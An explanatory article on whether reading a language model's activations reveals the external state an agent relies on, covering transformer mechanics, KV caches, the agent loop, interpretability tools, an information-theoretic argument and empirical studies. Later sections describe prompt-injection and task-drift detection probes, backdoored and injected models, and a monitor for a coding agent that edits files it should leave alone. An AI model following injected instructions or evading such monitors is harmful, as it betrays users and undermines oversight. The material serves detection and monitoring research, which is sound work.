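# Does reading a language model's activations reveal the external state it depends on?

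## What are activations, and what counts as external state?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the model's behaviour by examining these activations.

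Language models now often run as agents. A program passes the model's output to search engines, command lines and file systems, and feeds the results back as new input. Much of what decides an agent's behaviour then lies outside the weights, in documents, files, program variables and notes from earlier conversations. External state is anything outside the weights that can affect what an agent does or how its work turns out. One argument is that a researcher who can read the activations needs nothing else, because outside material can influence the model only by passing through it. Judging this argument requires knowing fairly exactly what passes through the network and when.

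### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary; a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may take several. The network replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's major language models, every layer computes two updates to the vector at each position and adds them to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step for layer ℓ as

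hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention update. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It typically holds about two-thirds of the model's parameters, according to Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. For each token it multiplies the residual-stream vector by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets a weight, and the output at i is the weighted sum of the values:

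w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with the sum over m ≤ i

oᵢ = Σ w(i, j) vⱼ, with the sum over j ≤ i

Here d is the length of a key. Each layer runs many such attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The sums stop at position i because a mask blocks every later token. So if a retrieved document comes before the user's question, the activations over the document are the same whatever the question is. Within a pass, a sentence in the document can affect the answer only if later positions attend to it, directly or through positions in between. To see how the question changes the model's use of the document, a researcher has to read activations at the question or after it.

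After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. One run of the network from its input to these probabilities is called a forward pass. Sampling code then picks a token and appends it to the input. The next pass needs that token, so the passes run one after another, and a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 of them.

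Activations are all the numbers a model computes during a pass, at every layer and position. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so for a text of 2,048 tokens the residual stream alone contains about 268 million values.

### The key-value cache

Running the whole text through the network again for every new token would repeat nearly all of the work. Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the serving software stores them in a key-value cache. Tarasov and colleagues divide generation into two phases. The first is a single pass over the whole prompt, which fills the cache, and the second is a series of short steps, one per generated token. At each layer, a short step computes a query, key and value for the new token, appends the key and value to the cache, and attends over everything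 in it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) summarizes the pattern as writing once per token and reading at every later step.

*Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) gives the cache's size in bytes as 2 × layers × heads × tokens × head dimension × bytes per number, which is about 1 GiB for Llama 2 7B with 2,048 tokens. The cache is large, but it is not a full copy of the activations. It stores keys and values, which are linear projections of the residual stream (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026), and omits the MLP's internal activations.

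A recording of activations that starts with the reply misses the activations over the document, which the network computed when it processed the prompt. While the model generates its reply, each step computes new activations for one position only, and the document affects the reply through its stored keys and values. Some serving systems also keep a cache from one call to the next, which raises the question of whether anything besides text can pass between calls.

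### The agent loop

A call is one request to the model: it supplies an input text, the context, and gets back a generated text. A session is a series of calls that share a conversation or task. Around the model sits the scaffold, the software that builds each context, runs the tools and stores the outputs. If S is the external state at some moment, one turn of the loop has four steps:

1. x = r(S). The scaffold selects parts of the external state and assembles them into the context x.
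2. h = f(x). The network processes x and computes the activations h.
3. a is drawn from h. Sampling turns the network's final probabilities into an action a, which may be a reply to the user or a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that the scaffold can execute.
4. S′ = g(S, a). The scaffold or the outside world carries out the action, and the external state changes.

Then S′ replaces S and the loop repeats. An action usually consists of many tokens, so f runs many times per call, and each pass also takes in the tokens sampled before it. For simplicity, h denotes the activations of all those passes together.

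Suppose a coding agent has to repair a failing test. S contains the repository, the conversation so far and the tool definitions. The function r copies the conversation and the tool definitions into x, but probably none of the source files. The model generates a command that runs the test. The function g executes the command, which may create temporary files, and appends the error message to the conversation. On the next turn, r includes that message in x, or perhaps only its last hundred lines. After dozens of turns, the record of inputs, outputs, actions and changes to the environment makes up a trajectory.

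Other papers divide the loop differently. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) separates a memory M from everything else, with one function that reads from it and another that writes to and manages it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives the environment its own transition function and uses h for the agent's history, not for activations. In the notation above, the memory and the environment both belong to S, the reading function belongs to r, and the writing and transition functions belong to g.

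Activations exist only in the second step. Both r and g are ordinary software: string formatting, database queries, file operations, a Python interpreter, an external web server. A researcher can log them and step through them in a debugger, but interpretability tools don't apply to them. The boundary is less clear when r or g uses a neural network. Du describes vector-indexed stores, in which a learned encoder turns each record into a vector and a search returns the records nearest to the query. That encoder is a neural network with activations, but they are not part of h. Similarly, if the scaffold asks a language model to summarise an old conversation, that separate call has its own h, which a researcher would also have to record.

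### The kinds of external state

Reading back external state means placing it in the context so that a forward pass processes it. Some kinds of state are read back on every call, others rarely or never.

| Kind | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Does the scaffold always read it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer (standing instructions) and the user (requests) | The session; standing instructions return in each new one | Yes, until the history outgrows the context |
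| Retrieved document | The author of the page or record, often unknown to the user | As long as the publisher or the index keeps it | No, only the passages that the search selects |
| Tool result | The tool, or the service behind it | Usually the session, as part of the history | Usually, on the next call, sometimes in shortened form |
| File | The user, the agent, or any program with access | Until something deletes it, often long after the session | No, only if a tool or the scaffold copies its contents into the context |
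| Program variable | Running code, including code the model generated | Until the process that holds it ends | No, only if the code outputs it |
| Memory store | The agent through a tool call, or the scaffold by a fixed rule | Across sessions, until deletion or expiry | No, only the entries that retrieval selects |

The kinds of external state overlap in practice. A web page can arrive as a tool result, then be saved to a file, and later be shortened to a one-line entry in a memory store that no longer contains the author's wording.

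Even the prompt is less reliable than the table suggests. Du reports that when the history no longer fits, some scaffolds keep only the most recent turns, while others replace older turns with a summary and later summarise the summary. In his example, an instruction from the first day of a long deployment, never to call the production database directly, survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. After that it has no effect on x, although a full transcript on disk may still contain it.

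Memory stores vary most, in form and in what controls them. An entry can be plain text, a row in a SQL database, a node in a knowledge graph, or code that the agent can run instead of generating it again. Some scaffolds use fixed rules to decide what to save and fetch, such as fetching the five closest matches from the past month. In others, the model calls memory functions as tools, so saving and searching are actions the model takes. Du also covers systems that train these choices with reinforcement learning. Whether the model or a rule decides matters for interpretability, because a model's choice to save a note comes from a forward pass whose activations can be examined, whereas with a fixed rule there is only the rule to examine.

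### Tools for reading activations

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model detects instructions aimed at it in a web page. She collects activations at one layer from contexts with and without such instructions, labels them, fits a linear classifier, and measures its accuracy on held-out contexts. High accuracy means the property can be decoded from that layer. But a flexible enough classifier can fit noise, so Barez and colleagues describe a control: train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Because probes need labelled examples, they can detect only properties that researchers have chosen to test for.

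A sparse autoencoder is a network trained, without labels, to encode an activation vector and then reconstruct it from the code. The code has several times as many entries as the vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. The remaining entries, called features, often respond to one recognisable kind of text. A person or another model assigns each feature a meaning based on the inputs that activate it most.

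Activation patching changes the computation instead of describing it. A researcher runs the model on two contexts, such as the same question with two versions of a document that differ in one date. She copies the activations at chosen layers and positions from the first run into the second, then lets the rest of the second run proceed. The resulting change in an output measure, such as the probability of the first date, is the causal effect of those activations. A cruder variant substitutes zeros or average values.

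Circuit tracing builds on this kind of evidence to find a circuit, a set of internal components that together produce a particular behaviour. Some methods test connections one at a time and drop those whose removal makes little difference. Circuit Tracer, which Barez and colleagues cover at length, replaces the MLPs with an approximation made of sparse features. For a given prompt, it then computes how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one. The resulting graph describes the substitute model, so its accuracy for the original model depends on how well the approximation fits. Most such methods explain one generated token at a time, and an agent's run contains many thousands of tokens.

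The newest tools are activation verbalisers, language models that take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary language. Developers can train one on questions about information they planted in the target model's prompt, so they already know the answers. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their verbaliser writes a description, a second model tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone, and training rewards the verbaliser for a close match. This objective doesn't require the description to be true, and the researchers warn that it can contain false details about the context, such as the name of a king the text never mentions. Barez and colleagues also worry that a verbaliser may recover the input text from the activation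 and then draw its own conclusions from the text. This is a particular problem for external state, because the description could be correct and still give no information about what the target model did with a document.

### Readings and interventions

A reading from a probe, sparse autoencoder or verbaliser shows, by itself, only a correlation with the input or the behaviour. Later layers may not use the information, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property it was meant to detect, such as the length of the page. To find out whether the model relies on what the tool detects, a researcher has to change it in the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

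Aghzal and colleagues both read and steer activations in a single study of a web agent that sometimes tries to use page elements that do not exist, such as a search box on a page without one. To read the activations, they train a probe on those at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, to predict whether the next action will contain this error. They then steer the model by pushing its activations along the direction the probe has found, and count how many errors disappear and how many correct actions break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test their verbaliser in a similar way. They take a description in which the model is planning to end a rhyme on "rabbit", rewrite it so that the planned word is "mouse", and convert both versions back into activations. They then add the difference to the model's activations as it runs and see which word it produces.

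Interventions have their own uncertainties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) ties their results to a specified distribution of inputs, so a component that matters for short prompts might not matter forty turns into a session. The conclusion also depends on the test. If the behaviour fails when a component is removed, this suggests that the component was necessary. Replacing everything else tests whether the component was sufficient, which is suggested if the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues note that small circuits seldom pass both tests, because models often have several routes to the same output. This redundancy also makes a removal that changes nothing hard to interpret. The model may not have used the information, or it may have had a second copy elsewhere in the context.

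## Why would reading activations be enough?

Probes, patching and verbalisers all work on the activations h and on nothing else in the agent loop. There is a short argument that this is no handicap, however much external state an agent has:

1. The weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so they cannot carry anything that the agent has just read or stored.
2. External state S can affect the model's output only through the context, x = r(S).
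3. The context can affect the next token only through the activations, h = f(x).
4. A researcher with access to the model can record every number in h.
5. Therefore any effect that S has on the model's action a passes through numbers that the researcher can record.

The five lines of the argument do not imply that reading h is enough to explain what the agent did. Most of the disagreement about the argument concerns the step from the fifth line to that conclusion.

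The premises are close to true for ordinary language models, with some exceptions. Some scaffolds restrict the sampling code to tokens that fit a tool's current format. A file that defines the format then affects *a* without passing through *h*, although a log of the restrictions would reveal this. Caches that a server keeps between calls also complicate the premise that *S* arrives only as context.

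### Where the argument comes from

No single paper seems to be the source of the argument in this form. The claim about access comes from a debate over AI risk. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose introduced what she called the white box argument for optimism about controlling AI. Neuroscientists can measure a living brain only coarsely, or with electrodes that reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons, whereas developers have "full read-write access" to a neural network. Belrose was mainly interested in what this access allows during training. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in small steps to improve performance, takes the whole internal computation into account. She argued that a model's plan to kill people therefore could not stay hidden from gradient descent, and that training would almost surely weaken the plan because it would not earn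 the model better human feedback.

That argument is about weights. Gradient descent never processes a web page that an agent retrieves a year after training ends, so the argument doesn't directly apply to external state.

Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope addressed the subject more directly in *AI is easy to control*, an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, quotes its further claims that developers fully control an AI's "sensory environment" and can reset its "memories" after each experiment, which makes experiments perfectly reproducible. In the notation used here, the claims are that developers control x and can restore S.

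Byrnes accepted that developers can view all of a language model's weights and activations, but denied that much follows from this. If a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, he argued, explaining satisfactorily why it doesn't output "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an airplane's designers can probably explain fairly soon why it tends to pitch left in thin air. Nate Soares made the same objection in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, writing that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them, and that interpretability research is progressing slowly. A commenter under Byrnes's post was more optimistic, expecting a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions within ten years, provided that developers did not keep switching to entirely different architectures.

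Byrnes also objected to the claim about resetting memories. He argued that if an AI learns while it runs, reading the morning newspaper makes it a slightly different system from the one the experiments tested. He meant systems that change their own weights, which language models don't do as they generate text. Belrose replied in the comments that researchers can include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn in different environments and observing the results. Language models with memory stores partly share this problem. Their weights stay the same, but a note saved on Monday can change the context on Friday, so a test with an empty store may not predict what the agent does with a full one.

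More recent work relies on the argument without stating it. In a 2026 report, the interpretability company Goodfire studied a coding agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model. When this agent changes a file it should have left alone, it usually does so with a single command. The researchers asked whether a monitor could read the decision from the model's activations before the agent writes the command, and how this compares with reading the model's written reasoning. The question makes sense only if the decision passes through h, as the argument requires.

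### What screens off what

The part of the argument that holds is a fact about how the network computes. The vector at the last position, after the last layer, determines the probability of every possible next token. If two different documents happen to produce the same final vector, the probabilities are the same too. In symbols,

P(next token | h, S) = P(next token | h)

The activations screen off the external state from the next token, which means that someone who already knows the activations learns nothing more about the next token from the external state.

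The same is true of a whole action, provided that h includes the activations of every pass that generated it. The final vector at the end of the prompt is not enough, because it fixes the probabilities for only the first token of the reply. Later tokens can still draw on the document through its cached keys and values.

Mutual information turns this into a statement about quantities. Entropy, written H(S), measures uncertainty about S in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss:

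H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), with the sum over all values s

The mutual information between S and x is the amount by which learning x reduces that uncertainty, on average:

I(S; x) = H(S) − H(S | x)

It is never negative, and it is zero when x and S are independent. To compare the context with the activations, one can split the information that they jointly contain about S in two ways:

I(S; x) + I(S; h | x) = I(S; h) + I(S; x | h)

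The second term on the left is the extra information about S that h gives to someone who already has x. It is zero, because the network computed h from x and had no other access to S. (Random sampling also affects h through the generated tokens, but the random numbers do not depend on S.) The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(S; h) is at most I(S; x). The same steps with h and a in place of x and h show that I(S; a) is at most I(S; h). Together,

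I(S; a) ≤ I(S; h) ≤ I(S; x)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Processing a signal can lose information about its source but never add any. The left half supports the argument for reading activations, because an action cannot depend on more bits of S than h contains. This holds for any network, regardless of its size or training.

### The text is equally complete

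The right half of the inequality is less welcome to anyone who hopes that activations reveal more than the input does. The context screens off S from the action in exactly the same way:

P(a | x, S) = P(a | x)

Anyone with the text x and the weights can rerun the network and recompute the activations over the context. If the recording covers all layers and positions, it also contains x, because the residual stream starts as the token vectors and a researcher can look up which token each vector belongs to. A full recording and x therefore contain the same amount of information about S, though a recording from one layer or position may contain less.

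Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for BERT, a 2018 language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume that the network never gives the same vector to two different words in context. This assumption is mild because, ignoring the limited precision of computers, there are uncountably many possible vectors but only countably many sentences. The network then maps sentences one-to-one onto sequences of vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about a word's grammatical role as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, at least in a certain sense, probing for linguistic properties "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and that researchers need a better definition of how easy a property is to extract.

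Suppose a monitor detects from activations that a retrieved web page contains an instruction aimed at the agent. Another monitor that reads the page has all the same information about it, so completeness gives the first monitor no advantage.

But the inequality takes the network as given and limits only what can be learned about S, while a researcher usually wants to learn about the network. Suppose the context contains two refund policies, one with a $50 limit and one with a $200 limit. The text alone doesn't show which policy the model took to be current, whether it skipped one, or whether it believed either. In principle, the text and the weights together determine all of this, but only through the computation that produces h. If reading activations has an advantage, it has to come from the intermediate results of that computation, which show how the model interpreted the text, which parts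 it selected and what it believed.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether activation verbalisers convey privileged information, which they define as information a researcher can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting. Two existing verbalisers received activations from Llama 3.1 8B and answered simple questions about the input, such as which currency a country uses. Llama itself got 64% right on average when it answered from the text alone. The better verbaliser also got 64%, and the other got 38%. With Ministral 8B, answers from the text alone were more accurate than either verbaliser's. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most tasks, answers based on the reconstruction were about as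 good as the better verbaliser's.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked questions that required privileged information from the target model. They trained only that model on biographies of people with made-up names and attributes, including their countries and favourite foods. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then reversed the roles and trained only the verbaliser on these facts. Depending on the method and attribute, it now produced the expected answer in 12% to 50% of cases. The target model had never learned them, so the answers must have come from the verbaliser.

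These results show that an activation reading has to beat a competent reader of the same context, and arguably also a researcher who edits the context and reruns the model. They do not show that newer verbalisers fail on retrieved text, because the models were small and the facts came from training rather than from a document in the context.

### A command that refers to unread data

Both halves of the inequality concern the model's action, not the action's effect on the world. A small example shows how much the two can differ.

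A folder contains files A, B and C. A separate list, S, names anywhere from none to all three of them, and its eight possible values are equally likely. The scaffold gives the agent the parity of S, a single line stating whether the number of entries is even or odd, but leaves the list itself out of the context. If the line is "even", the agent issues the command "delete every file listed"; if it is "odd", the agent issues "archive every file listed".

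| Files on the list (S) | Line in the context (x) | Command (a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | Delete every file listed | No change |
| A, B | Even | Delete every file listed | A and B gone |
| A, C | Even | Delete every file listed | A and C gone |
| B, C | Even | Delete every file listed | B and C gone |
| A | Odd | Archive every file listed | A in the archive |
| B | Odd | Archive every file listed | B in the archive |
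| C | Odd | Archive every file listed | C in the archive |
| A, B, C | Odd | Archive every file listed | All three in the archive |

S has eight equally likely values, so H(S) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Once the model has read "even" or "odd", four lists remain possible, so H(S | x) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The context therefore contains 3 − 2 = 1 bit about the list. By the inequality, the activations contain at most 1 bit about the list and the action depends on at most 1 bit, which is the amount needed to choose between the two commands.

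The result depends on all three bits of S. Each of the eight lists leads to a different outcome, so someone who inspected the folder and the archive afterwards could work out what the list was. There would still be eight outcomes if the agent ignored the parity and always issued the delete command, even though its action would then depend on no bits of S.

This does not violate the data-processing inequality, which applies to chains in which each step receives only the previous step's output. The action is the end of such a chain, but the result, S′ = g(S, a), also depends on S through a route outside the network, because the software that carries out the command opens the list itself. Someone who has read h perfectly still lacks 2 bits about which files the agent deleted or archived, so h does not screen off S from the result.

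The text doesn't either, since x contains the same single bit. If the scaffold had read the list back before the command ran, all 3 bits would have been in the context, and a researcher could have asked whether the model noticed a file it should not touch. Agents often run code on data they have not read into their context.

### Four claims about a reading

When someone reports that activations reveal the external state behind an agent's behaviour, they may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

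- The information is present in the activations.
- Some practical method can decode it.
- It explains the action.
- It explains the result of the whole run.

The derivation supports only the claim that h contains the information about S that affected the action a. If a depends on one bit of S, then h must contain at least one bit about S. The derivation doesn't establish where in h that information is or what form it takes.

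Information can be present in activations but infeasible to extract. If a context contains the product of two very large primes, it determines both primes completely, so they count as present in x and in h, yet no known probe or model could extract them in any reasonable time. Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Pimentel and colleagues show that the uncertainty a probe removes, measured by its cross-entropy, is at most the mutual information between the property and the activations, so a probe gives a lower limit. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the information is present, while a failed one may only mean that the researcher needs a better probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, contrary to the common advice to prefer simple ones. That seems right for measuring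 how much information is present, but it is less helpful for finding out what the model could readily use, because a powerful probe may perform computations that the later layers never do.

Information that can be decoded from a model's activations may not explain the model's action. Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe to predict when a web agent will try to use missing page elements. Its AUC is 0.80, meaning that it ranks a random error above a random valid action 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrects 85% of the errors and breaks 7% of the valid actions, which is much stronger evidence than the prediction alone. But a small change in how the prompt lists the available actions removes much of the steering effect. Patching shows that the list affects what the agent does, but not which property of the list causes the errors. In half of the valid steps, the agent had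 already used the same element, so it could recover the element from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list. Aghzal and colleagues regard these results as a partial explanation.

Explaining every action in a run may still not explain its outcome, as the file example shows. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanations of agents should address the whole trajectory, since success or failure depends on a sequence of decisions and observations. They had a language model check the execution logs of two agent benchmarks for broken rules, without telling it which runs had succeeded. Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and runs with this fault were 49% less likely to succeed. Methods that score how much each feature contributed to an outcome could find such patterns across many runs but could not reliably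 identify what had gone wrong in a particular one. The comparison did not include activation readings, and the 49% is a correlation between a judge model's labels and success. But the logs did contain each run's tool calls and observations, which is where a researcher would have to look for anything that S contributed without passing through the network.

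## What have activation readings shown about material a model has just read?

A run's logs record which documents and tool results the model received, but not how it interpreted them. Since 2024, researchers have tried to read that interpretation from activations. Some compare their readings with a classifier that reads the same text, which is the most important comparison for the argument. Others compare their readings only with a few simple statistics, or with what the model writes about its own decisions.

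### Instructions inside a document

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or other document, hoping that a model will follow it while reading the document for someone else. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) call the resulting departure from the user's request "task drift". They looked for signs of it in six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

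Their method runs a model twice. In the first pass the context x₀ contains only the user's request, and in the second the context x also contains the document. Both contexts end with a sentence asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. At each layer ℓ the researchers record the activation at the last token, before the model generates anything, and subtract:

Δₗ = hₗ(x) − hₗ(x₀)

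The subtraction gives the probe a reference point, so it can test for an added task without having been trained on the user's task.

To train the probes, Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, into Wikipedia paragraphs. The test documents contained malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), none of which appeared in the training data. At the best layer, a linear probe reached an AUC above 0.99 on every model. At layer 0 the AUC was only 0.62 to 0.83, so most of the signal came from later computation.

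The probe's advantage over text classifiers was small. On the researchers' own test set, the probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.996, against 0.988 for Prompt Shields, a proprietary text classifier, and 0.974 for Prompt Guard, an open one. On a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, which included long documents, several languages and encoded text, the probe scored 0.934 and Prompt Shields 0.959. Retraining the probe on similar data raised its score to 0.989. This last comparison is probably the fairest, because Prompt Shields was also trained on similar data, but the two systems still differ in more than their access to activations.

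The better reason to use activations is that the same words can affect a model differently in different contexts. When the prompt warned the model that the text contained instructions to ignore, the drift signal fell considerably. In another test, on Phi-3 3.8B, the poisoned documents asked a question directly ("please answer"), while the clean ones included the same question in ordinary prose, followed by its answer. Probes on two early layers barely distinguished poisoned from clean documents (AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58), but probes on later layers reached AUCs of about 0.99.

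However, the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model obeyed the injected instruction. The probe therefore detects that the model has processed something as an instruction, which is useful as a warning but doesn't predict whether the model will obey. The researchers also measured obedience in a separate run, without the added sentence about listing requests, so the activations they read did not come from the run that generated the reply.

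Later work has questioned what such probes learn. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter test for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Its injections appear as a banner on the screen, as an entry in the text description of the page's elements, or in a tool result. The probes receive 107,520 numbers per step from Qwen2.5-VL, but the data come from only 80 trajectories, so a probe could easily pick up an incidental difference between injected and clean steps. The conversation may be one such difference, judging by the title of a newer study, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026).

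### Facts stated in the context

A drift probe gives a single score for a whole document. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025; first released in 2024) tried to recover individual facts in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. If the context reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method should output the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It first probes each token for the kind of thing it names, such as a person or an occupation. It then has to match each person to the right occupation, because a list of two names and two jobs doesn't show who has which job.

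Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They also tested models that answered unfaithfully because of a prompt injection, a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in training) or gender bias. A biased model might answer that Laura is the nurse even when the context says otherwise. In all three settings, they found that the decoded propositions still matched the context.

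Anyone who reads the context already knows that Greg is the nurse. The probe instead provides evidence about where the error arises. The model seems to have represented the facts correctly and then failed to use them in its answer. This conclusion depends on the probe reading a representation that the model uses, rather than just recovering the sentence. The tests also used a fixed set of possible predicates and properties, whereas a retrieved document can contain any kind of fact.

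Facts that change are harder to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move between seven boxes, each holding up to three objects. It trained 100 yes-or-no probes, one per object, on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. Probes for the contents of all the boxes together had low accuracy at the final token, and the paper concluded that the model does not keep a consistent overall state there. Even modest accuracy can overstate how well such probes work, because most objects are absent from most boxes and a probe that always answers "not present" is often right. A monitor that reads only the last position might therefore miss the current state of a file or a shopping basket, although the text fully determines it.

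### Answers that depart from a retrieved text

Sometimes a model retrieves an accurate document and still writes something the document contradicts or doesn't support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied why, mainly in Llama 2 7B. It separately scored how much the retrieved text and the knowledge stored in the weights influenced each generated token.

For the retrieved text, they take the tenth of its tokens to which an attention head gives most weight, average the final-layer vectors of those tokens, and call the average e. The external context score of a head is the cosine similarity between e and the final-layer vector hₙ of the current token:

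E = e·hₙ / (‖e‖ ‖hₙ‖)

For stored knowledge, they look at the residual stream just before and just after an MLP. They convert both vectors into next-token probabilities with the model's final matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, and measure how far the MLP has shifted them. The shift is the parametric knowledge score P, calculated as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A response is more suspect when P is high in certain late layers and E is low in certain heads:

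suspicion = α ΣP − β ΣE

The coefficients α and β are positive and were fitted to labelled responses. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average E in truthful responses than in unfaithful ones. Adding noise to the attention scores of the suspected heads, or amplifying the suspected MLPs, reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did.

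On RAGTruth, a hand-labelled dataset, the best version of the method for Llama 2 7B reached an AUC of 0.746. RAGAS, which compares the response with the retrieved text, reached 0.729, and the best earlier method based on hidden states reached 0.716. The lead over RAGAS was larger for Llama 3 8B, at 0.752 against 0.678. These text-based methods date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how the method would compare with a current language model that reads both the document and the answer. The version that did best on Llama 2 7B also relies partly on the text itself. It uses attention to pair passages of the response with passages of the document, but measures their similarity with a separate embedding model.

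Activations helped more with diagnosing errors than with detecting them. According to Sun, Zang and colleagues, the attention heads sometimes failed to attend to the relevant passage, but more often they attended to it and the model lost the information during generation. The document and the answer look the same in both cases, but the remedy may differ, since highlighting the passage would help only in the first case.

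### Whether a tool is needed and whether a run will fail

More recent studies use activations to predict how well an agent will perform. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations, before it writes anything, indicate that it needs a tool. They built a benchmark of 18 environments in which some tasks are easy without tools, such as naming the capital of France, and others are practically impossible without them, such as answering questions about invented events. They labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one.

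Linear probes on the activations from all layers at the last input token predicted these labels with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen and Llama models. The researchers trained each probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. The probes also worked within each level of difficulty, with AUCs from 0.83 to 0.96, so they were not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

The probing analysis compares this with the models' own written reasoning about whether to use a tool, which was a poor guide. When Llama 3.1 8B had to reason first, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. A classifier trained on the questions would be a stronger baseline, because the text shows the size of the numbers in a multiplication, for instance, and much of what makes a question obscure.

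Sun, Liu and colleagues then used the probe's prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, whereas the best alternative with comparable accuracy cut them by 4.2%. The probe is therefore useful in practice, but the result doesn't show that the model's own choice depends on the signal the probe reads. The model receives the prediction as text, so a correct prediction from any other source might work as well.

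Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted whether an agent's whole run would fail. One of their environments was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product, selects its options and buys it. After each of the first six actions, a linear probe read the residual stream at the action's last token, and the scaffold stopped the run early if the failure score exceeded a threshold.

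The main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded. Recall in this study is the share of eventually successful runs that pass all six checks, so a target of 0.95 means losing at most about one success in 20. Losses can add up across checks. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. The researchers therefore searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most while keeping recall at the target.

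With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop and a recall target of 0.95, using the activation probe to stop runs early saved 41.6% of the tokens the agent would otherwise have generated, compared with 9.9% for a monitor restricted to observable behaviour. With Qwen 2.5 7B on TextCraft, a crafting game, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%, respectively. Ruan and colleagues did not measure savings in time or money, and extracting activations on a live server adds overhead.

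The behavioural monitor was deliberately simple and used five features: the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average for earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the text so far, and a count of earlier rounds in which the environment's reply contained words such as "error" or "invalid". Adding these features to the probe did not improve it, so the activations apparently already contained any useful information the features provided. But the monitor never used the content of a product page. The gap between 41.6% and 9.9% shows the value of activations over simple statistics, and a language model that read the transcript might close much of that gap, though it would take more compute to run.

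The WebShop probe's AUC was 0.59 after the first action, before the agent had seen the result of any action, and 0.90 after the third. This rise would fit a probe that detects how the model has taken in the search results, although the later figures exclude runs that had already finished. In TextCraft with Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC was already 0.86 after the first action, which suggests that the probe there mostly reflects how hard the task is for the model.

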